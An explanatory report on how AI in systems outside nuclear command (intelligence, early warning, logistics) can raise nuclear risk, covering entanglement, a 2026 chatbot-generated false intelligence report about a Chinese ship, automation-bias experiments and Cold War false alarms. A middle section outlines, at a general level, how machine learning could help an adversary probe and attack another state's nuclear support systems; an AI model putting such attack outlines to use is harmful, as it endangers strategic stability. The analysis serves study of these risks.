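# How AI outside nuclear command and control affects the risk of nuclear war

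## How systems outside nuclear command can change the risk of nuclear war

Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect the risk of nuclear war without taking part in a decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Armed forces are adding machine learning and autonomous machines to surveillance, intelligence analysis, communications, logistics and the software that advises commanders. These systems affect what leaders believe about an adversary, what they fear from it and how much time they have to decide. A misinformed or frightened leader may give an order that a better informed one would withhold.

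In *Command and Control in the Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), James Acton, who co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes how defences against non-nuclear missiles could raise the risk of nuclear war. American early-warning satellites detect nuclear missiles, but they also cue the defences that shoot down non-nuclear ones. If the United States were fighting a conventional war against Russia or China and its missile defences were working well, the enemy would have an ordinary military reason to attack the satellites with non-nuclear weapons, because its own missiles would then get through more easily. The attack would also leave Washington less able to see a nuclear strike coming. General William Shelton, a former head of US Space Command, said in 2014 that losing a single satellite could end the country's continuous watch for nuclear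 launches. In the Nuclear Posture Review of February 2018, a statement of US nuclear policy, the United States threatened to consider a nuclear response to such attacks. The president would have to choose between carrying out that threat over an attack that had probably killed nobody and dropping it, which would make other US nuclear threats somewhat less credible.

This chain of events can happen without AI, but AI can also play a part in it. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, by Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in June 2025, describes a hypothetical example. A state uses AI to mount a sophisticated cyberattack on a space system that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, and the victim responds as if its nuclear deterrent were under attack.

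Such effects are usually called "higher-order effects", a term from Avin and Amadae's essay *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons* (2019), in an earlier SIPRI volume. First-order effects are changes in nuclear risk that follow when a state puts AI or autonomy into nuclear command and control or into the systems that deliver nuclear weapons. Higher-order effects follow when a state puts either into "more peripheral systems", which shape the conditions in which someone makes a launch decision but don't make or transmit that decision. Avin and Amadae stress that these systems' influence on nuclear risk is more indirect but no less real.

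Their essay covers only added danger, but the same channels can also lower the risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists better early warning and better tools for verifying arms control among the possible stabilising uses. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, still expects the risks to outweigh the benefits wherever AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces the human role in them.

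### Deterrence, escalation and entanglement

Nuclear deterrence rests on the ability to retaliate. A state with a second-strike capability can absorb a nuclear attack and still respond with nuclear weapons, so an attacker has little to gain by going first. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles help provide this capability because they are hard to find. Counterforce attacks, which target an enemy's military forces, especially its nuclear weapons, threaten it. A government that expects to lose its weapons to such an attack has a reason to use them early. Oliver Guest argues in Rethink Priorities' *Examining pathways through which narrow AI systems might increase the likelihood of nuclear war* (2023) that even a mistaken belief that the weapons are vulnerable is enough to raise the risk of a first strike.

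Specialists call a situation strategically stable when no nuclear-armed state has an incentive to strike first. Shanahan prefers Acton's wider definition, under which a relationship is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to change its forces out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons in a crisis. The wider definition suits systems outside nuclear command better because their effects can appear years before any crisis. SIPRI, for example, thinks China's nuclear build-up is probably driven partly by worry about advanced US conventional weapons, which China expects to become more autonomous.

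A false report matters more when a state plans to act quickly. Under a policy of launch on warning, a state fires its missiles once its sensors report an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. Russia and the United States keep forces ready to launch within minutes. France has no such policy, and China and India typically store their warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which gives them more time to discover an error. However, Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, judged that China was considering a switch to launching under attack, more likely as a temporary measure in a crisis than as a daily routine. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan are so short that either government would have to decide quickly whatever its policy.

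The literature distinguishes three kinds of escalation by what the escalating state intended. Escalation is deliberate when a state means to cross the other side's threshold, inadvertent when it acts on purpose but does not expect the act to cross that threshold, and accidental when the act is a mistake or nobody authorised it. Systems outside nuclear command can contribute to all three. Leaders who read surveillance data as proof that they are about to lose their missiles may deliberately strike first. An attack on early-warning satellites would lead to inadvertent escalation if the attacker wanted only to win a conventional battle. A crew that opens fire because software has misidentified a target escalates by accident.

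Acton's satellites are an example of entanglement, in which nuclear and conventional forces share systems or use closely connected ones. *Under the Nuclear Shadow* (Hersman, Younis and colleagues, 2020), a study of surveillance technology and crisis decisions, recounts that the United States kept the two apart for most of the cold war. Its warning radars and satellites collected information almost exclusively on nuclear forces. This changed with the Gulf War of 1991, when commanders found that strategic satellites and communications made conventional strikes far more precise. The United States later gave up several communications systems reserved for nuclear use, including the Emergency Rocket Communications System, and newer satellites carried both nuclear and conventional traffic. The United States may now also have to rely on conventional surveillance to detect a nuclear attack, because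 hypersonic weapons and long-range cruise missiles can elude the traditional warning sensors.

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes three ways that strikes on shared systems could start a nuclear war that neither side had planned. The first is crisis instability, in which a state fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them first. The second is misinterpreted warning, in which the victim mistakes a strike with conventional aims for the start of a nuclear attack. The third is the damage-limitation window. The United States openly plans to reduce the harm of a nuclear war by destroying enemy nuclear weapons before they can hit it. If it thought that its command system was about to be attacked, it could worry that the chance to do this would be gone by the time the war turned nuclear, and it might escalate to keep that chance.

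Acton later added a preface to clarify that he does not think the United States can disarm Russia or China. Both would keep their second-strike capability. He argues that the pressure remains because political leaders in a large war might be reluctant to give up the option of trying and might not understand how badly it would work. His argument rests on incentives and declared plans, and no war between nuclear powers has tested it on this scale. It does have a firm factual basis, since the United States has few warning satellites and they serve two roles.

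Acton attributes the growth of the problem to better non-nuclear weapons, heavier reliance on shared systems, fewer backups on the US side and war plans that target the enemy's command networks. He does not list AI as a cause. SIPRI adds that AI is likely to make the problem worse if either side comes to believe that it makes attacks with these non-nuclear capabilities more effective. Cyber operations also carry a danger of their own. Acton notes that a state that discovers an intruder in its early-warning network may be unable to tell whether the intruder is spying or preparing to destroy the network. Tools that make intrusion easier would give states more occasions to mistake one for the other.

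### What Avin and Amadae think can go wrong

Avin and Amadae treat deterrence as a problem in computer security. A nuclear force must meet an "always/never" requirement, which means it must always be ready for use on legitimate orders and never be open to compromise. They state this as a security policy under which authorised people must always be able to detect a threat that calls for a nuclear response and to launch that response, and unauthorised people must never be able to launch anything.

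In computer science, a system's trusted computing base is all the protection mechanisms that enforce its security policy. The trusted computing base of nuclear deterrence therefore has to include at least every system whose failure or capture would undermine deterrence policy. Detection is part of that policy, so the base includes sensors, intelligence systems and the networks that carry their data, as well as launch codes and missile crews.

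Machine learning makes this base harder to defend. In rule-based automation, a developer writes rules that other people can read and check. A machine learning developer specifies and tests a learning procedure, but the system's behaviour emerges from large amounts of data, and nobody can examine it as closely as a list of rules. Attackers can exploit this difference with adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a trained model reliably commit an error, such as misclassifying an object in an image. By 2019, researchers had studied this weakness heavily but had not found a robust solution.

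Autonomy also makes systems harder to secure. Security engineers try to limit a system's attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker can interact with it, for example by restricting what the system can do or disconnecting it from every network. An autonomous system cannot work under such restrictions because it needs many inputs, often from networks, to perceive its surroundings and act on them.

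A state introduces all these weaknesses into its own systems. Avin and Amadae also consider how an adversary could use machine learning against a state, even one whose own nuclear systems don't use it. In one of their two scenarios, country A wants to be able to monitor or disrupt the computers behind country B's nuclear forces. It uses machine learning to search procurement records, budgets and logistics data for clues about B's hardware and software. It then searches the code for patterns of common mistakes. Where it doesn't have the code, it feeds the system large numbers of inputs and looks for failures, a heavily automated technique called fuzzing. Finally, it attacks through computers it has taken over in a third country, using traffic that imitates normal activity on the network.

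In the other scenario, country A profiles legislators, officers and potential recruits in country B and tests messages on them until it finds some that work. It might send stories of nuclear accidents to cautious people, and figures on the arsenal's cost to people who favour small government. A's aim may be to deprive B's nuclear forces of money and talent, or to make B less likely to answer an ambiguous threat with a nuclear attack.

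Avin and Amadae think that covertly impairing an enemy's forces undermines deterrence, even though it might seem to promote peace. Deterrence depends on states being able to see each other's readiness, and covert operations make that readiness uncertain. A state that doesn't know its forces have been impaired may issue reckless threats, while one that suspects sabotage may overestimate its vulnerability and act first.

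Avin and Amadae say that both kinds of attack existed in the cold war, and that machine learning and autonomy make them cheaper, larger in scale and harder to trace, which may make some previously impractical attacks feasible. They do not measure how much cheaper an attack becomes, because the necessary information is partly or entirely classified.

They also concede that it is "not always easy" to chart a scenario that starts with the compromise of a particular peripheral system and ends in the unauthorised launch of a nuclear weapon, or to describe how an adversary would interfere with an authorised launch. But they argue that the systems are there for a patient and well-funded adversary to explore.

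The case that systems outside nuclear command could lead to a hijacked missile is rather weak, because a hijacking would take a long series of successful intrusions, the last of which would have to defeat the best-protected systems a state owns. But most of the higher-order effects that matter do not require a hijacking. In the chain of events Acton describes, a peripheral system changes what the president knows and fears, and the president may then order an authorised launch. This path is shorter and easier to trace, but it is harder to prove, because one has to show that a leader would have decided differently with better information.

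### Why attention to launch systems misses these effects

Most of the literature that Avin and Amadae surveyed in 2019 dealt with first-order effects. This emphasis is understandable, because a machine that could launch a nuclear weapon on its own would be an obvious danger. But the best-studied systems are also the best guarded, since awareness of the threat has led to much better security for core command systems. Shared satellites, intelligence networks and logistics systems are often not considered nuclear and receive less scrutiny.

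Caution slows the adoption of AI in nuclear command itself, while the systems around it adopt AI sooner. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems or formal decision procedures, but he thought AI would almost certainly be integrated indirectly, through neighbouring systems. The contrast may not be so sharp, since he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, who told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Outside nuclear command, adoption has been fast. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, released a strategy that aims to give three million civilian and military personnel direct access to leading AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a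 war’ between US and China* (2026). That spring, US forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst had produced with AI, according to the same article and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

An inventory of nuclear command systems can also mislead an attacker. Avin and Amadae point out that an adversary may not know that a network has a nuclear purpose, and so may plan what it thinks is a conventional operation while the victim sees an attack on its nuclear capabilities. Unlike the attacker Acton describes, who may know about the satellites' dual role but discount it, this attacker is unaware of the network's nuclear role, so avoiding known nuclear targets would not prevent the mistake.

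Even when a human decides whether to launch, peripheral systems can influence that decision, and much of their influence comes before anyone has raised the question. Shanahan particularly worries that nuclear decision-makers may not realise that AI has shaped their picture of events. A flawed output from one model can pass into a second system and then into an assessment that does not mention AI. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes people less likely to stop the error. Hersman and colleagues describe a related problem that can arise even when the data are good. Officials in a crisis may receive more information than they can interpret, from technologies they do not know well. They may then freeze, fall back on what they already believed or dismiss a vital report because they distrust its source.

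Guest estimated that the effects of narrow AI (systems built for particular tasks) make nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely, assuming no transformative AI arrives. He attributed about 45% of the added risk to weakened second-strike capability, 30% to delegating launch authority to machines, 20% to a degraded information environment and 5% to incidents with conventionally armed autonomous weapons. On these figures, about 70% of the added risk lies outside delegated launch authority. They deserve little weight as measurements, because Guest calls them subjective, did no modelling and relied mostly on reading from early 2022. But they illustrate that someone can take the danger of automated launch seriously and still expect most of the added risk to come from elsewhere.

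### Where nuclear command ends

Which systems count as outside nuclear command depends on the definition used. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people and equipment through which a state orders and controls its nuclear weapons. US doctrine defines NC3 broadly. *JP 3-72* (2020), the armed forces' joint publication on nuclear operations, gives the NC3 system five functions: situation monitoring, planning, decision making, force direction and force management. Situation monitoring includes warning of an attack and identifying the type of attack.

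Shanahan, citing Air Force doctrine, defines the same functions more fully. Situation monitoring includes information on possible targets, emerging nuclear powers and "worldwide events of interest", and force management includes the training, maintenance and logistic support of nuclear forces. The US Air Force's *Nuclear Operations* (2020) quotes a description of the nuclear command and control system that also covers reconnaissance. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of an official handbook, counts warning radars and infrared satellites as NC3 equipment and says NC3 also relies on commercial satellites and non-secure telephone lines.

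Taken literally, this definition would leave few systems on the periphery. A program that schedules repairs for nuclear bombers would belong to nuclear command, and so might one that summarises foreign news for a duty officer. By contrast, Avin and Amadae's examples of peripheral systems include satellites that relay communications and images, simulators on which planners test strategies, and the networks that bring news to the public and to civilian officials. Shanahan repeats the official definitions but places intelligence sensors, conventional weapons, information networks and decision-support systems in an adjacent layer. He says that the Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and that a "staggering number" of others feed into the nuclear enterprise or could.

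SIPRI distinguishes between AI in NC3, AI in nuclear delivery platforms (such as Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone) and AI in non-nuclear military applications. The first two correspond to Avin and Amadae's first-order effects, and the third to their higher-order effects. An important difference is early threat detection, which SIPRI, like US doctrine, includes in NC3.

Below, we draw the line between first-order and peripheral effects closer to the launch decision. An effect is first-order if the AI or autonomy is in a system that makes, transmits or carries out that decision. Early warning, reconnaissance and logistics count as peripheral even when they serve only nuclear forces, because they influence the decision through what leaders believe, fear or can do. A false signal on a missile-warning screen, like a false statement in an intelligence report, does harm only if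 somebody believes it.

Early warning is the hardest system to classify as inside or outside nuclear command. Under launch on warning, a president may have a few minutes to accept or reject what the sensors report, which is close to handing the decision over to the warning system. Avin and Amadae list nuclear surveillance separately from NC3 but would keep machine learning out of both.

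## The AI-assisted intelligence report on a Chinese ship, 2026

In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used a chatbot to help produce the report, and the finding was false. The chatbot's error brought US forces close to a confrontation with another nuclear power, although the chatbot had no role in nuclear command. No public account suggests that anyone considered using a nuclear weapon.

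### What CNN's sources described

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) is based on accounts from four anonymous people familiar with the episode. An analyst in special operations asked a chatbot about intelligence reporting from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. The chatbot combined publicly available information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals, and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear weapons components.

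The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and distributed it. The report circulated across the military, which planned to intercept the ship. Officials looked more closely only just before the operation, when they discovered that AI had helped generate the report and found the chatbot's mistake. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

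All four sources described the plan to intercept the ship, but only two said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two and another source said that military aircraft were in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". Many outlets have retold the story, but they rely on CNN, so they don't independently confirm it.

CNN could not learn what the cargo really was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the ship's name and the exact date are not public either. Lillis and Cohen do not report whose weapons programme the parts supposedly belonged to, or what prompted the late check. Knowing what prompted it would help most in judging how close the United States came to boarding the ship. If a routine review before the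 mission exposed the error, the safeguards worked, though late, but if the check happened only because one official was suspicious, the next false report might get through.

The analyst may have had several tools to choose from. A July letter from Senator Warren's office (2026) lists eight companies, among them OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, with agreements to deploy their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Pentagon announced these agreements on 1 May, which may have been after the episode. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. If the analyst used a public service, that was presumably also a security breach, because the chatbot worked with secret material.

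Neither the Pentagon nor the Hawaii command responded to CNN's request for comment. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, later asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They also asked whether other serious failures of AI-assisted targeting had gone undisclosed. Their letter cites the public reporting and contains no new evidence about the ship. In a report dated 14 October, the Pentagon's inspector general named the department's seven main management challenges for 2027. The list, as summarised in ExecutiveGov's *DOW IG Names Top Seven Challenges for FY 2027*, includes fraud, the strength of the industrial base and deterring China, but not errors by AI, though this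 omission does not rule out an investigation.

### How a chatbot's answer became military intelligence

The false claim carried more authority at each stage, although no new evidence supported it. It began as an answer on an analyst's screen, then became a finding in a report that looked like any other, and finally the basis of a military operation.

US intelligence agencies have rules that should make this difficult. SC Media's *Finished intelligence without the tradecraft*, an article in the cybersecurity trade press, describes Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets nine standards for analytic work. The first requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources and identify which sources support each judgement. Others require them to explain how confident they are, consider alternative explanations and separate information from judgement. Each agency must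 also evaluate its reports against the standards.

Enforcement depends on being able to question the author. A reviewer can ask an analyst which source supports a sentence and why they rejected a competing explanation. If a language model generated the sentence, there may be no such reasoning to find. The model can write "we assess with moderate confidence" when nobody has assessed anything. SC Media's article covers generated summaries in general and not the ship report, but its description fits the report well.

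The analyst's second use of AI, to format the document, could make the report more persuasive without adding any claims, because military officials trust the standard format. When people wrote these reports themselves, a well-constructed one was some evidence that a trained analyst had worked through the sources. A chatbot can now produce the same format in seconds, whatever the quality of the work behind it. Nobody has said publicly whether the chatbot's first answer included caveats that were lost in the rewriting. Even if it included none, a reader who saw the original exchange would have known that software had connected the manifest to a weapons programme.

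Combining public records with intercepted signals may have made the finding more persuasive, because readers normally treat agreement between separate sources as corroboration. Here the chatbot had joined the two, so an error by the chatbot could have produced any apparent agreement. Secrecy also limits how many people can check the original intercepts.

People were involved throughout, from the analyst who read the chatbot's answer and chose to distribute it to the other officials who read the report and the commanders who acted on it. The analyst was best placed to catch the error, having the underlying intelligence and knowing that the finding came from a chatbot, but apparently trusted the answer. Later readers had less reason to doubt it because they could assume that the analyst had checked it. A claim can therefore seem well checked because many people have passed it on, even if none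 of them checked it.

Several of CNN's sources also blamed working habits, saying that AI had put analysts under pressure to publish faster and that young analysts were more likely to trust the tools uncritically. One source said the intelligence agencies had seen other hallucinations, in which a model presents invented or incorrect information as fact. The source gave no number, so nobody outside government can tell how often false findings reach a finished report. The ship report is an example of the unnoticed AI influence that worries Shanahan, though at a much lower level of command.

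Errors from sources other than chatbots can pass through an organisation in the same way. On 28 February 2026, in the first US strikes of the war, American forces hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children, according to a letter from three senators (Senator Kaine's office, 2026). The letter attributes the strike to outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which allegedly listed the school as part of a military base. One analyst had questioned that listing in 2019. The senators also cite reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on the old data.

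Shanahan said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If he is right, the shortage of people who can check a target predates the chatbots, and producing reports and target lists faster gives those people more to check.

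### Experiments on automation bias

Psychologists have studied automation bias for decades, mostly in aviation and medicine. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in a military setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a preregistered experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. The researchers then gave them a suggestion, attributed it to either a human analyst or an AI, and let them change their answer.

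The participants' knowledge of AI affected how they used the advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. The difficulty of the task, the participants' confidence in themselves and how competent the adviser was said to be also affected how they used the advice.

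This pattern is a warning for an organisation that gives AI tools to everyone at once, since many users will soon know enough to rely on the tools but not enough to recognise their failures. Frequent use may not solve the problem, even for the young analysts whom CNN's sources described as natives on these tools, because knowing how to use a chatbot is different from knowing when it is likely to be wrong. The experiment is limited as evidence about the ship because its participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a mistake, and they were identifying an aircraft, not interpreting a mass of documents.

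A smaller experiment from 2025 comes closer to the analyst's situation because it involved professionals and a chatbot. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received the chatbot's advice unaltered and scored about 85%. The other half received advice in which the researchers had planted errors on three of the six cases, and they scored about 73%.

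Some of the doctors followed bad advice even though they had the facts of each case in front of them, as the analyst had the reporting on the manifest. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and diagnosis differs from intelligence analysis, but the result suggests that a training course alone will not be enough. Both experiments also leave out a large part of what went wrong in 2026, because the participants knew they were receiving advice and gave their own answers. The officers who prepared the boarding were reading a colleague's report and had no reason to watch for a machine's mistakes.

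### The Pentagon's push for speed

The analyst worked in an organisation whose leaders wanted people to use AI as widely and quickly as possible. The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Department of Defense, set out Hegseth's AI strategy in a memorandum dated 9 January. The memorandum opens with President Trump's policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The plan to give leading models to some three million personnel applies at every level of classification. The department announced that seven "pace-setting projects", each with one accountable leader and an aggressive timetable, would drive the work in warfighting, intelligence and administration. One aim was to convert intelligence data rapidly.

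Hegseth told the department's AI office to devise measures of "AI deployment velocity" for these projects within 30 days and to report on them at least monthly, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*. "Speed wins; speed dominates," he said. Monthly reports on deployment speed give an office a strong reason to deploy its tools quickly, and checking their output takes time.

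Hegseth had already launched GenAI.mil, a platform of AI tools for military staff. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people used it within five months. Hegseth promoted it as a way to conduct deep research and format documents, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. The analyst used AI for much the same tasks, but nobody has established that the tool was GenAI.mil.

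US officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different AI tools under different orders and safety standards, with no single standard for checking what the tools produce. The Pentagon has six general tenets for responsible AI, set out in a 2021 memo, that call for oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz directed a review of the tenets for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. She points out in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that a memo does not have the force of a department instruction.

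The GAO surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published its report on 14 October 2026. Six project teams had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and the survey did not cover analysts' everyday use of chatbots.

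The Pentagon's responsible AI division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). Officials told the GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office was being restructured. These few staff were supporting the responsible use of AI in a department where more than a million others were using one platform alone. By April, the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its own implementation plan. A council meant to share good practice between the services and agencies did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, partly because its organisers were busy writing guidance on generative AI.

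### What AI offers intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have good reasons to want these tools, because the agencies collect far more material than people can read, and human analysts also make mistakes when they never reach the right document. Before the chatbot boom, a Silicon Valley company under contract to collect and analyse unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking used AI to get results that far exceeded those of human analysts working alone, according to Fortune (2024).

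The war with Iran gave the Pentagon newer examples. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told the Senate about an AI-assisted system that collects and passes on intelligence. His command had used it since the first day of the war to steer large drones and crewed aircraft away from Iranian threats. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee in May that the war was proving the worth of AI in combat. He thought the remaining question was how to extend it to three million users. Officials also told CNN that the United States must not fall behind in case it one day had to fight China.

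Conley and Stanley's claims are plausible, although they favoured the programmes they were describing, and are compatible with the failure over the ship. A tool that searches for traffickers gives investigators leads to follow up, and a false warning of an air defence battery may only make a pilot take a detour. But a false finding of nuclear weapons components can lead armed troops to board another country's ship. The case for AI is strongest where a person will check what it finds or where a false alarm would do little harm.

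Removing AI would not eliminate errors of this kind, because human analysts also make them without chatbots. In 1993 the United States accused the Chinese freighter *Yinhe* of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American ships and aircraft followed it for weeks, but an inspection in a Saudi port found none of the chemicals.

AI makes a plausible report easier to produce, and its effect on the total number of false reports depends on both the share that are false and how many are produced. The Maritime Executive observes that recent frontier models invent less than older ones. If a better model halved the share of false reports but analysts produced three times as many reports, the number of false reports would still rise by half. Neither figure is publicly available for military intelligence.

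### Whether the report "almost started a war"

The Maritime Executive judges that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. Perfil finds too little public evidence to say whether it would have led to a clash. A nuclear war would have required several further steps:

1. The boarding turns violent, or the Chinese government decides that it needs a military response.
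2. China attacks American forces, either in the Middle East or closer to home.
3. The United States strikes back, and the two governments fail to stop the fighting.
4. The war threatens something that one side considers vital, or damages systems that its nuclear forces depend on, such as early-warning satellites.
5. A leader concludes that using nuclear weapons is better than waiting or losing, and orders an attack.

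Leaders could stop at any of these points, and past disputes suggest that they usually stop early. The *Yinhe* affair ended in Chinese protests and a demand for an apology. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after US intelligence misidentified the building, killing three Chinese citizens. China suspended military contacts with the United States but did not retaliate by force. These precedents offer limited reassurance, because relations between the two countries were different in 2026 and the United States was already at war in the region. Still, mistakenly boarding a ship without killing anyone would have been a smaller provocation than bombing an embassy.

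A boarding would also have exposed the error, because the troops would have searched the cargo and found no weapons components. That would have embarrassed Washington but removed its reason for further action. Sinking the ship would have destroyed the evidence that the report was wrong.

CNN's sources indicate that US forces came close to an armed boarding of a Chinese ship on false grounds. The public evidence does not support the stronger claim that the report almost started a war. Any fighting that followed a boarding would have been inadvertent escalation. The episode probably added very little to the risk of nuclear war. The concern is that false reports of this kind could become frequent, or that one could arrive during a crisis in which the first few steps of escalation had already happened.

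The senators want analytic standards that would keep every AI-generated error out of finished intelligence, especially where a report might lead to the use of force against a nuclear-armed adversary. No standard will eliminate every error, but the Pentagon could require analysts to mark the findings that a model produced, and require someone other than the author to check the original sources before any such use of force. In Global Times' *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, similarly argued for checking information against multiple sources. In the same article, Shen Yi of Fudan University called for US–Chinese mechanisms to prevent technical failures from escalating into security crises, and thought the two countries could do this without sharing algorithms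 or sensitive data. Both men spoke as analysts in a state-run newspaper, not for the Chinese government.

Preparations for boarding a ship allow some time to check a report independently. Leaders would have much less time to check a false report that an adversary was dispersing its missiles or had attacked an early-warning satellite. In 1983, a Soviet officer had only minutes to judge a false missile alarm.

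## The Soviet false missile alarm of 1983 and machine learning in early warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. It then reported four more launches. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in command, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He correctly told them it was a false alarm.

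The Soviet Union was unusually nervous in September 1983. On 1 September it had shot down a Korean airliner that drifted into its airspace, killing all 269 people on board (WGBH, *Stanislav Petrov, the Man Who Saved the World, Dies at 77*, 2017). Its intelligence services were searching for indirect signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. The warning satellites were also new, having been added to the Soviet command system that year. Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, which gave leaders 15 minutes at most to respond. Satellites that detected the launch itself might give them 30.

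Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, conclude that sunlight reflected from clouds probably caused the alarm. Warning satellites look for infrared light from a rocket's hot exhaust, but sunlit clouds also shine in the infrared. Soviet engineers tried to avoid this by choosing orbits from which the satellites saw the American missile fields at a shallow angle, on the edge of the visible Earth. A rising missile would then stand out against black space, while reflected sunlight would lose much of its strength on its long path through the atmosphere. However, the atmosphere also hid a missile for roughly the first minute of its flight, which delayed detection.

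That night the satellite Cosmos 1382, almost 32,000 kilometres above northern Europe, was in line with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Light from high clouds over the base would have passed through much less absorbing air than usual. Near the autumn equinox, the clouds could also reflect the sun like mirrors instead of scattering its light. The viewing geometry was meant to suppress sunlight but would have made it far stronger, and each new patch of sunlit cloud would have looked like another launch. Forden and colleagues infer from the geometry that the clouds were there, but a later Soviet change fits their explanation. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic as a backup, so that it could always see the missile fields from two angles, at least one of them free of reflections.

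The screen in front of Petrov showed the word "launch" in red, and a board rated the warning as highly reliable. A full check of the system would take ten minutes, according to Boing Boing's *The story of Stanislav Petrov*, and he could not wait that long if the missiles were real. The system's designers were proud that computers, not people, judged whether a signal was a launch. Petrov relied on knowledge that the computers did not use. He expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* explains. The radars detected no missiles, but this helped him only later because they could not have seen any for some minutes even in a real attack.

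The popular claim that Petrov prevented a nuclear war is probably an exaggeration. At least three higher command centres would have assessed the alarm, and the Soviet Union had organised its forces mainly to retaliate after nuclear explosions on its territory. Forden and colleagues are less sure what the launch arrangements were at the time, and they think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically. According to the journalist Don Sweeney, Petrov believed that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack. Even then, others would have had to believe the report before anyone launched a missile. The alarm is still good evidence of how warning can fail, because the computers mistook a natural event for an attack and gave it a high rating.

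### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

Two American failures from the same period did not involve sensors. In one, on 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet strike. Press reports blamed a training tape loaded by mistake. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) corrects this account. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulation reached the live display in a way nobody could later reproduce.

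An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 missiles were on their way, and then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from phoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board.

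In June 1980 a computer at NORAD began changing zeros into twos in routine messages about the number of missiles launched. Commanders saw reports of 2 and then 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off the alert because the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. The Pentagon later blamed a 46-cent chip but could not make it fail again in tests.

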